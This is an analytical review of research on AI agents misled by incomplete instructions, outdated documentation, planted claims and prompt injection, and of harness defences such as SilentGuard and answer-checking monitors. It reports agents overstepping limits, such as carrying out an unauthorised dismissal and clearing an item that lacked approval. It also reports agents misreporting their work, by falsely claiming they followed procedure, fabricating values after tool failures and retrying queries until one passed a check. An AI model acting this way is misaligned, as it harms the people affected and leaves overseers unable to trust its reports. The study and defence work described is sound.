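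The researchers built 64 tasks with this structure, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each had five requirements that a program could check. The owner's opening message covered at most two of them and could include a mistaken idea about the solution. In one task, the owner proposed splitting database text at every comma, even though some quoted values contained commas. The agent could discover the missing requirements by reading the project's files and records, replaying recorded runs or doing experiments.

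An agent could submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, another model playing the owner described one visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, without naming the unmet requirement. For comparison, each agent also did the tasks with a complete instruction and only one submission. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met all five requirements.

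| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, up to four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
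| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The eight stronger models lost 53 to 67 percentage points when they had to work out the missing requirements. The four smaller models mostly failed even with complete instructions, so we can learn little from them about how agents weigh evidence.

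To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 100 failed attempts with partial instructions and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a replay that printed the violation, but never made an edit to fix it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Implemented the owner's wrong belief despite contrary records | 10 |
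| Never ran the decisive experiment | 5 |
| Broke a requirement it had already met | 4 |
| Got stuck in a loop, ran out of room or otherwise collapsed | 24 |

These mistakes need different corrections. In the 25 attempts, the agent should have followed the project's rule instead of its own idea. In the 21, it should have acted on its own check, and in the 10, it should have believed the records over the owner. Making agents trust written material more, or less, would fix some of these failures and cause others.

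The task designers didn't let any file state a requirement outright, so the agents had to piece the rules together from definitions, introductory notes and recorded runs. The 25 therefore don't show that agents often ignore a plainly stated requirement. In one task, a nightly check for unwanted changes to a company's settings, GPT-5.6-Sol met two of the five requirements on its first submission. After the owner reported a problem, it removed that symptom, tested the program against its own interpretation again, and resubmitted the same files twice. Those tests couldn't show that the interpretation was wrong.

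Liu and colleagues conclude that agents should treat an instruction as evidence of what the owner needs. When they told the eight stronger models to do so, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first submission than when told to carry out the request literally. That is a large gain, but the literal version forbade the agents to infer any further requirements, which few developers would want. Every task also had unstated requirements by design, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same approach would lead an agent to overrule an owner who wanted exactly what they asked for.

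### Standing policies

An owner who asks for a retry module wants working payments, so the agent can depart from the exact wording of the request to achieve that. It has much less freedom to depart from a company policy. If the policy requires a signature and nobody has signed, the agent has a reason to stop but no evidence that the policy is wrong.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such policies, using 65 office tasks set in ten fictional companies in areas such as insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each company has files and simulated services such as email, chat and a calendar, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages governs the work. The requests are ordinary, such as dealing with today's unread email according to the handbook. The researchers changed the authorities, thresholds and procedures for every task so that an agent can't rely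 on a handbook it has seen before.

Programs then check the final state of the files and services against 824 criteria. About 72% of these cover what the agent had to do, and the rest cover what it must not do. Each task has 12.7 criteria on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In the July 2026 results, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of its attempts.

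The strict grading accounts for part of this. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading models' scores, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could touch, and missing even one of these can be serious.

In one of the failures, the handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every attempt the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, which included revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one attempt, it searched for the written authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

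In another task, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 item, mistook the junior analyst who had incurred the expense for the financial controller, and cleared the item. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result it had not opened, which had expired the day before. It then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Nearly all the failed attempts that the researchers read ended with a similar claim.

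Panavas and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so the 63.8% is not the rate at which agents follow a message instead of a policy. Nor should an agent always follow the handbook over other sources. In one task, the handbook's author had emailed changes to the procedure for exit interviews, and the user told the agent to prefer her email. Her email and the vice president's arrived in the same way, but they differed in whether the sender had the authority to change the procedure. The agent could check the vice president's authority in the handbook and the author's in the user's request.

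### Sorting lines into descriptions and rules

Xu and Wu propose that developers train models to check descriptions against the code and to follow rules. This would help in clear cases. An agent would confirm a folder's documented location before relying on it, and it wouldn't treat a colleague's skipped tests as permission to skip its own.

Many lines are harder to sort. A description can be worded as a command, like the line about print(), and a rule can be worded as a prediction. In the handbook with the dismissals, the clause beginning "Notification will come from the HR Director (Nicole Ashford)" is a rule, but it also describes who holds the post, so it can't be sorted as a whole. If Ashford had left the company, the name would be out of date, but the agent would still need authorisation.

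Whether a sentence is a description or a rule can also depend on who is reading it. The shop's agent should check the statement "Amounts are in dollars", but the same statement may be a requirement for an agent that maintains the payment service.

A half-finished migration is hard to interpret even if the agent knows that the instruction file is stating a rule. Suppose the file specifies print, but nine of a project's twelve modules use logging. If the three that use print are the newest, the team is probably moving to print and the agent should use it too. If they are the oldest, the team has probably moved to logging and forgotten to update the file.

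Even the dates can mislead, because coding agents usually follow a file even when it is outdated. The three newest modules might use print only because agents wrote them from the old line. The agent should look for a decision by a person, such as a change whose stated purpose was to replace logging with print. Tan and colleagues thought many bugs arise in a similar way, when developers update some code and its comments to match a new assumption but leave other code based on the old one.

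Some apparent conflicts disappear once the agent knows what the document was meant to cover, because the document makes no claim on the disputed point. *READU* (2026), which describes a tool for finding and repairing errors in README files, attributes 14 false alarms to documents that were deliberately incomplete, such as a list of examples. Another five came from relying on incomplete or outdated evidence, or on the wrong source. *CASCADE* (2026), which generates tests from documentation, reports a related problem with documents that didn't specify which error a program should raise for invalid input. The tests assumed one error, and the program raised a different but reasonable one.

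When a document doesn't match what an agent observes, asking what the people responsible would change if they knew is more useful than asking whether the line is a description or a rule. If a folder path were wrong, they would almost certainly correct the line, but if an authorisation were missing, they would stop the dismissal. When the mismatch involves a convention, the agent often can't tell what they would change without the history or an answer from the team.

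When the agent can't find out which reading is right, it can often choose an action that works under both. In Hoppscotch, it could leave the function and its comment alone, report the mismatch, and count the collections directly wherever its own new code needs the number.

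## Honest documentation errors compared with prompt injection

A false line in a document isn't always a mistake. Suppose the shop's agent learns about the payment service from a web page that anyone can edit, and the shop owes a dishonest customer $25. The page could mislead the agent in several ways:

- In an honest error, the author believes the service counts in dollars when it counts in cents. The agent sends 25, and the customer receives 25 cents.
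- In a planted claim, the service really does count in dollars, but the customer has edited the page to give cents. The agent sends 2500, and the customer receives $2,500.
- In an injected command, the customer has added a sentence telling AI agents to refund the order twice.

Somebody planted the text to redirect the agent in both of the dishonest cases, but most research on prompt injection is about commands.

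| | Honest error | Planted claim | Injected command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's intent | To inform | To mislead | To take control |
| Form of the text | Usually an assertion | An assertion | A command |
| Tuned to deceive | No | Yes | Often |
| How often it occurs | About 2% of file paths in instruction files, about 10% of tool descriptions | Depends on who can edit the source and what they would gain | Depends on the same things |
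| Whether the agent can check it | Often, with a test or trial call | Often, unless the attacker also controls the check | A command is neither true nor false, so the agent can only find out whether the user wants it |
| If the agent complies | The task may go wrong in a way nobody chose | The task goes wrong in the attacker's favour | The agent does something the user never asked for |

In both honest documentation errors and prompt injection, outside text changes what the agent does, even though the agent hasn't established that the text is true or, if the text is a command, that the user wants it carried out.

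Intent still affects how much an agent should trust a document. The earlier calculation assumed that 5% of lines are wrong, regardless of how much an error would cost. Someone who edits a page for money will change the line that pays best, so lines are more likely to be wrong where errors cost more. The $152 threshold for running a check is therefore too high for a page that outsiders can edit. An attacker may also be able to edit a second page to match the first, whereas two honest authors working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

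### Authority to instruct and factual credibility

OpenAI describes its version of the instruction hierarchy, the chain of command, as a framework for "deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". It determines who may give the agent orders, but not whose factual claims are right.

A source can have authority without being credible. The people who ran Anthropic's hacking tests had the authority to instruct the models, but their statement that there was no internet access was false. Just as often, a source is credible but has no authority. The payment service has no right to tell the shop's agent what to do, yet its reply of 2500 is the best evidence the agent has about the units. The agent should believe the number and still ignore any command that comes with it.

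An agent that finds an injected command on a page should also trust the page's facts less, because whoever added the command could have changed the numbers too. But a wrong unit on an otherwise ordinary page is little reason to suspect an attack, since honest mistakes are common.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives file attachments, quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. It makes an exception when users delegate authority implicitly. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to build a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to act on instructions in AGENTS files, README files and relevant code comments. The agent should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases,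 it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer.

How closely the agent should follow a file depends partly on where it came from. In OpenAI's example, an AGENTS.md in the current folder probably deserves more trust than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

Trust here means willingness to follow instructions. If "no trust" in web pages also meant disbelieving them, an agent couldn't use the web to look anything up. An outdated line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is clearly intended and low-risk, so an agent that obeys it is doing roughly what OpenAI asks.

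A prompt injection can closely resemble a documentation error, because both can be false statements. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has to decide whether a website comment is spam, and the comment includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". OpenAI lists this under malicious instructions, but the note is an assertion. The model can easily reject it because the rest of the comment advertises a cryptocurrency. A wrong unit in a manual would come with no such obvious clue.

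In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The assistant should notice that the instructions include disabling two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrator access, and ask the user to confirm. It can notice the problem because these instructions contradict ordinary security practice. If the page only named a setting that the company had since replaced, it wouldn't contradict anything the assistant knows.

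OpenAI comes closest to addressing honest errors in its guidance on users. OpenAI says a model shouldn't follow an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and if a user may have left out a "not" or misremembered something, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. The same rule would work well for manuals.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents, search results and reports from other copies of Claude working on parts of the same task as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information. For example, if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but shouldn't simply carry them out.

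Anthropic also says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", and should be sceptical of content from low-quality websites. This is the right approach to deciding how much to trust a document, because it gives Claude a starting level of trust for each kind of source and a condition for changing it.

It doesn't settle harder cases, such as which source Claude should believe when an official manual and a well-established tool, both respectable sources, disagree. Silent errors are also a problem for the "clear evidence" condition. For example, the shell is among the most well-established software, yet it reported success when the pyflow test command ran no tests.

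Both documents set rules for models, so they are poor evidence of what models do. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude.

### False content without commands

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied planted claims in about 11,000 runs. Their software altered what tools returned to an agent, without adding any commands. The main experiments used five models from 2024, each limited to ten tool calls per task.

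In the first part, the agents judged whether 150 claims were true, using ten search results for each. The researchers planted false text in some of these results. The table shows how often the agents reached the wrong verdict, leaving out cases where they declined to give one.

| False passages among the ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

A single false passage caused most of the harm. Trusting it may be less irrational than it looks, because the other nine passages may have contained little about the claim, and the agents couldn't consult any other source.

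Plain writing misled the agents most. False passages in the style of a news agency produced wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal prose full of citations and 36.9% for vague, informal prose. Most manuals are also written in a plain, neutral style, so an honest error in one would be more persuasive for the same reason.

Zhan and colleagues also report that cautious wording made agents more likely to reject true claims. Agents rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased with words like "results suggest" and 6.8% of the same claims phrased with "results prove". The wording made little difference for false claims. This effect would hurt honest authors who say what they are unsure of, but the evidence for it is weak. The extra rejections came from only two of the five models, and going by the percentages, each model seems to have judged about 15 true claims in each wording.

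The second part tested a different weakness by having agents write a literature review, following references from one scientific paper to the next. The researchers added fake papers whose references led to more fakes and eventually back to the start. One fake was a survey of Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. Qwen2.5 named it as a key paper and spent three quarters of its look-ups inside the loop.

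Four of the models entered between 25% and 96% of these traps. The fifth, Llama 3, entered only 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It retrieved a paper and followed a reference in 8 of 450 runs, and entered the trap in 7 of those.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and avoiding traps are separate abilities. They trained a statistical model to predict when one kind of attack would succeed, then tested it on the other kind, and did this in both directions. The scores were 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also repeated both tests on newer models, with half the search results false.

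| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Wrong verdicts fell from an average of 58.4% in the older models to 42.5% in the newer ones. The newer models entered traps 72.7% of the time on average, the same as the older models excluding Llama. So getting better at rejecting false claims didn't keep the newer models out of traps, though they wasted fewer look-ups once inside.

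The researchers also state that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but their results don't really support this. The two newer models that did best on false claims also did best on traps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the older group on both, again excluding Llama. With so few models, the safest conclusion is that a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Similarly, Kumar and Chopra found that models that resisted a user's wrong opinion still accepted the same answer from a "verified source".

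Honest documents can also waste an agent's effort without making it believe anything false. Two pages of a manual might each refer to the other for the details, for example. But an accidental dead end, such as an outdated path, often produces an error message, whereas a deliberate trap always leads to another plausible page.

Zhan's agents had no independent way to find out the truth, but the agents in Sheng, Wang and Zhou's *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (2026) always did. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to an address. The agent then reads that this address is out of use and that it should use a newer one. The original address still works, but the agent sends the report to the other one without checking. The misleading text is partly a request, so this is a less pure test of false assertions than Zhan's.

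The researchers' software generated 55 cases from 11 scenarios, such as choosing which backup to restore or deciding whether a database migration may go ahead. Fourteen combinations of model and harness attempted each case five times. In 3,206 of the 3,850 runs (83.3%), the agent acted on the misleading claim and did the wrong thing. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 96.4%.

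Even the best combination was very uneven. It made no mistakes in 25 runs of the database scenario. In one of those runs, it read a downloaded script, realised that running it would overwrite the decision it had to make, and checked the current records first. But it failed all 25 runs in two other scenarios, which involved choosing a login method and a source of billing data. Sonnet can evidently check a claim before acting on it, but it doesn't do so reliably.

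These rates come from a stress test in which every run contained a misleading claim. The software used each round's results to design the next, which may have made the cases harder. Sheng and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as failure rates in real use. Their study is relevant to honest errors because its scoring does not depend on intent. A claim could be stale, wrong or malicious, and a run failed if the agent relied on it without consulting the available evidence and did the wrong thing as a result.

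### Which defences carry over

Ranking messages, as the instruction hierarchy does, would not catch an honest documentation error, because the error contains no instruction to refuse. Detectors of injected commands look for signs such as text that addresses an AI model or asks for something unrelated to the task. A false statement like "Amounts are in dollars" has no such signs, and a detector that flagged it would also have to flag the same sentence when it is true.

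Broader suspicion catches some false content but has serious drawbacks. In a preliminary test, Zhan and colleagues tried a filter that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and spotlighting, which prompts the agent to scrutinise tool outputs.

| Defence | Planted claims that succeeded | Traps that succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
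| Filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

Spotlighting prevented 27 successful deceptions per 100 attempts but lost 29 of every 100 clean tasks. If a deception and a lost task are equally bad, spotlighting is worth using only when more than half of all tasks contain a planted claim. If instead 5% do, and spotlighting works equally well on honest errors, believing a false claim would have to be about 20 times as bad as losing a task to justify using spotlighting. It could make sense for an agent that reads hostile web pages and controls a bank account, but not for one that reads its own project's manual.

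Limits on what an agent may do cap the damage from an error whatever its cause, though they don't detect the error. If the shop's harness blocks refunds over $100, the $2,500 refund fails whether a customer forged the page or an honest author forgot to update it. The 25-cent refund still goes through because it is within the limit. The agent could also send a report to the wrong address if it has permission to upload files.

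Sheng and colleagues inspected the source code of four open-source harnesses (Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenCode) and found that all four enforce limits on actions, but none enforces any check of the evidence behind an action. At most, they include advice to the model about verifying claims.

Tracking provenance means keeping a record of where each piece of text came from attached to that text. This should help considerably against planted claims, since the harness could mark a page that anyone can edit. It helps less against honest errors, because a mistake in the official manual comes from a trusted source. The record would still show that a sentence in AGENTS.md came from the manual, and a date or version number might show that the page is older than the software. Of the four harnesses, only OpenClaw even partially supported labelling sources, and none kept general records of how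 current its information was.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose combining provenance with permissions. They divide an agent's work into belief, intention and permission, and would let an action proceed only if this ratio is high enough:

(trust in the belief × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action

If the ratio of trust to risk is high, the agent acts alone. In a middle range it asks the user, and below that the system blocks the action. For example, suppose trust in the belief equals the probability that the manual is right, trust in the plan is 1, and the risk is 0.6. Before the trial call, the probability is 0.95, so the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6. After the call contradicts the manual, the probability is 0.51 and the ratio falls to 0.85. This is below 1, which Shi, Du and colleagues give as an example of a level at which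 the system should refuse.

This rule carries over well because it applies whether the doubt comes from an attacker or an old manual. But something has to raise the doubt first. Without the trial call, the manual would keep its 0.95 and the wrong refund would go ahead.

### Whether honest errors belong under security

Many engineers would call an honest error a reliability fault rather than a security problem, because security deals with opponents who adapt. A fix that removes 99% of honest errors is a great success, but it may achieve very little against an attacker, who will look for the cases it misses. Treating every manual as hostile also does harm, as the lost clean tasks show.

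This is a good argument for measuring the two problems separately. The average failure rate over ordinary documents is the right measure for honest errors, while a test of attacks should look for the worst a determined opponent can do. A combined score would be useless for either purpose. Sheng and colleagues take a middle position, calling the defect they study "a core agent reliability problem with security relevance".

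The absence of intent to deceive is a less convincing reason to keep honest errors out of security work altogether. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into suffered a security incident even though nobody had meant to deceive the models. Attackers can also exploit honest errors. If an outdated page sends agents to a web address that its owner has abandoned, an attacker can register the address and control what the agents find there.

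The agent also can't see the author's intent. If the page gives the wrong unit, the text may be identical whether the author was careless or dishonest, so a remedy that depends on telling the two apart will fail in these cases. Shi, Du and colleagues similarly trace a wide range of attacks to one cause, an agent keeping the same permissions however unreliable its beliefs have become. They count hallucination as an instance of the same problem, although no attacker is involved.

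The main remedies that help against both honest errors and prompt injection are limits on risky actions and checks against the real system before the agent acts. Other remedies address only one of the two problems. Correcting outdated lines doesn't protect against forged ones, and the instruction hierarchy stops injected commands but doesn't catch honest mistakes.

A check that works against both honest errors and prompt injection may need to be stricter against an attacker. Suppose the page about the payment service also gives the address of a test server, and the agent uses that server to check the units. If the page is just wrong about the units, the test will probably reveal the error. If a customer forged the page, the address may lead to a server that the customer set up to confirm the false claim. To guard against that, the agent has to get the address from somewhere the customer can't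 edit.

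## Agent designs that check before they trust

Sheng and colleagues found that none of the four harnesses they inspected enforces a check of the evidence behind an action. Researchers have built experimental systems that do. Some act when a tool result arrives, some when the agent is about to answer, and some while the model reads retrieved text. Others correct the document before any task begins.

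### Withholding suspect values

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied services that ignore part of a request and still report success. They sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research services, and ten of them returned the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. If a manual gets a filter name slightly wrong, an agent that follows it will often get a wrong count that looks normal.

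Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the harness and tests results against invariants, which are relations that must hold if the service works correctly. For a count with two conditions, A and B, the invariant is:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A correct service returns 90 for the tumour samples that passed and 30 for those that didn't, which adds up to 120. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 both times, which adds up to 240 instead of 120. The harness sends the extra queries itself, so the test requires neither the right answer nor another model. The harness repeats the test for every condition, using two extra queries each time.

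SilentGuard has other exact checks too. It rejects any request with a parameter that isn't on the service's published list, and it changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes. Where no exact relation exists, it learns regularities from earlier correct replies, such as the type of a field. Since a learned regularity can be wrong, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of correct replies that fitted it. The harness then follows four steps:

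1. If a result passes every check, the agent receives it unchanged.
2. If a result fails, the harness sends the same request again and releases the new result if it passes.
3. If the second result also fails, the harness removes the value when the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% or less. Otherwise it leaves the value visible and adds a warning.
4. When the agent gives its final count, the harness accepts it only if it came from a query that passed. It rejects any other count twice, then answers that the count can't be determined.

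A learned regularity needs 98 correct replies to reach the 1% threshold. None had more than 52 in the experiments, so only exact checks removed a value.

In the main experiment, seven open models counted records in a catalogue of 400. The service had one of six silent faults, and that fault repeated on every call. Dip and colleagues compared SilentGuard to warnings and to a judge, a separate model that rated each result as trustworthy or suspect.

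| Safeguard | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Judge advises, without the extra queries | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge blocks, without the extra queries | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge advises, with the extra queries | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge blocks, with the extra queries | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Harness runs the check and warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
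| Same warning, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Warnings failed even though the agents noticed them. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on correct results to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the judge saw the extra queries and flagged a result, the agent still reported the flagged count 77.4% of the time. Allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, which suggests they had assumed they had to give a number. Depending on the model, between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong. Without a check, 73.3% of answers were wrong even with this permission, since nothing in the reply suggested a problem.

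Removing the number from the harness's output also matters. In a variant that refused unchecked counts but left them visible, up to 24.8% of a model's answers were wrong. About half of these errors came from agents that tried other queries until one passed and then reported its count.

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. With a fault present, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended with "cannot be determined". Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair, in which the harness computes the count another way. This recovered 57.3% of the correct answers and left only 3.0% wrong. But on six new kinds of fault, tested without a model, automatic repair returned wrong counts in 102 of 216 cases and marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts, all from faults that its check couldn't detect.

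The test closest to an ordinary documentation error used nine real services and documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. Without a guard, agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Its check against the published parameter list was responsible, since that check alone reduced wrong counts to 21.0%. It rejected the bad name before the request went out and told the agent which names were valid. In effect, the harness found a conflict between the documentation and the specification and used the specification.

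This doesn't work when the parameter name is right but something else is wrong. In another test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid parameter. With only the parameter list, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

SilentGuard wouldn't catch the error in the payment manual either. An order's total equals the sum of its items whether the amounts are in dollars or cents, so relations among the service's own replies hold either way. Reading back a refund of 25 would also just return 25. The agent needs a fact from outside the service, such as the price of the T-shirt.

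Newer models need this protection too. Without a guard, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs. SilentGuard cut that to at most 1.4%. A plain warning was nearly enough for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3% wrong), but not for Terra (53.9%) or Luna (63.2%).

### A separate checking model

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) put the check at the end of the task, when the agent submits its answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, made one tool fail in each run, and compared the final answers with the truth. They counted an answer as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

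Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in fabrication. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it depended more on the type of fault than on the model.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% |
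| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run with incomplete data, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750. To confirm that the returned content caused the fabrication, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

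Their remedy is a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which monitors the agent. After the first visible error, it reviews every step and can send the agent a correction. In an early version, the monitor also judged whether the final answer was fabricated, but it couldn't tell. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues therefore moved most of the final check into ordinary code:

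1. The code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results.
2. If the answer should be a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. This comes before any objection to a missing value, because a correct total may not appear in any single result.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate it.
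4. If no problem has turned up, the monitoring model checks only whether the agent answered a different question.

After an objection, the agent can revise its answer and resubmit it once, so a mistaken objection needn't cost a correct answer.

The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With only the code checks at the end, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points but correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recalculation sometimes rejected correct answers because it didn't match what the task asked for, such as a total converted to another currency.

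The monitor helped least when data was incomplete, which was also when fabrication was most common. It cut fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data, it never acted because no error message triggered it. The code checks couldn't help much either, because when an agent receives only half the rows, its total can still be correct for those rows.

A false document poses the same difficulty. Checking an answer against everything the agent read will catch invented facts, but not false ones that the agent read. If the agent opened the payment manual with a tool, "amounts are in dollars" appears in a tool result, so an answer that repeats it would pass the check.

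Two simpler measures had mixed results. Telling the agent never to invent values cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not help with incomplete data. Letting the agent reason in writing before each action seems to help more, because fabrication rose to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues removed that reasoning.

### Conflicts in retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a system, TCR, that alerts the model when a passage may contradict what it knows. TCR calculates three scores: how well the passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how likely the model is to know the answer by itself (self-answerability).

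The first two scores come from two encoders, which are networks that turn text into lists of numbers. Ye and colleagues trained them on facts, each paired with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the contradiction might name Kraków instead. The topic encoder learns to place the contradiction close to the original fact, and the factual encoder learns to place it far away. A passage that scores high on topic and low on consistency is a likely conflict. TCR turns the three scores into a few extra inputs before the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

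In a test of conflict detection, TCR scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for prompting alone, on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When 30% of the passages were distractions, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points with TCR and 18.4 with prompting. With TCR, the model generated text at about 94% of its normal speed. But the method needs access to the model's internal inputs, so it only suits models that developers run themselves.

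One of Ye and colleagues' main results is doubtful. They report that TCR reduced the rate at which misleading passages override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. In their detailed results they label this measure "lower is better", yet for Llama-3-8B it rises from 19.5 with prompting to 61.9 with TCR. The label may be reversed, since elsewhere they treat a drop in the same measure as a loss. Even if it is, none of their six comparisons with prompting shows a difference of 29.3 points.

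They also found that a model replaced its own answer with the passage's about 42% of the time when self-answerability was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Their rule is therefore to trust memory above 0.7 and otherwise examine the passage. But these figures don't measure whether the model chose correctly. If the payment service switched from cents to dollars last month, a model trained before the change will be just as confident about cents, and the rule would make it ignore a correct manual. When a confident memory conflicts with a recent document, there is good reason to run a check, but TCR has no way to run one.

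### Repairing the document by trial

The other approach is to find and fix false statements in a document before an agent relies on them, which could help every agent that reads the document later. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, introduced DRAFT, which rewrites tool descriptions by trial and error. One model generates a request and calls the tool. A second compares the result with the description and suggests changes. A third rewrites the description and proposes what to try next. The cycle then repeats with a request that differs enough from the earlier ones.

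In one example, the description of a tool for looking up people included an old note about a change to the service. DRAFT looked up the person with the number 12345, checked the result, and rewrote the description to explain the tool's output and give an example. It stops when two successive versions are nearly identical, though both could contain the same mistake. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) later adopted DRAFT in its design for an AI search system.

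*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors in tool documentation by automatically generating requests in ordinary language and checking whether the tool crashes or the agent gets a wrong response. According to *PALADIN* (2025), a paper on recovery from tool failures, *ToolFuzz* found more than 20 times as many documentation-related failures as prompting methods did, across 67 tools.

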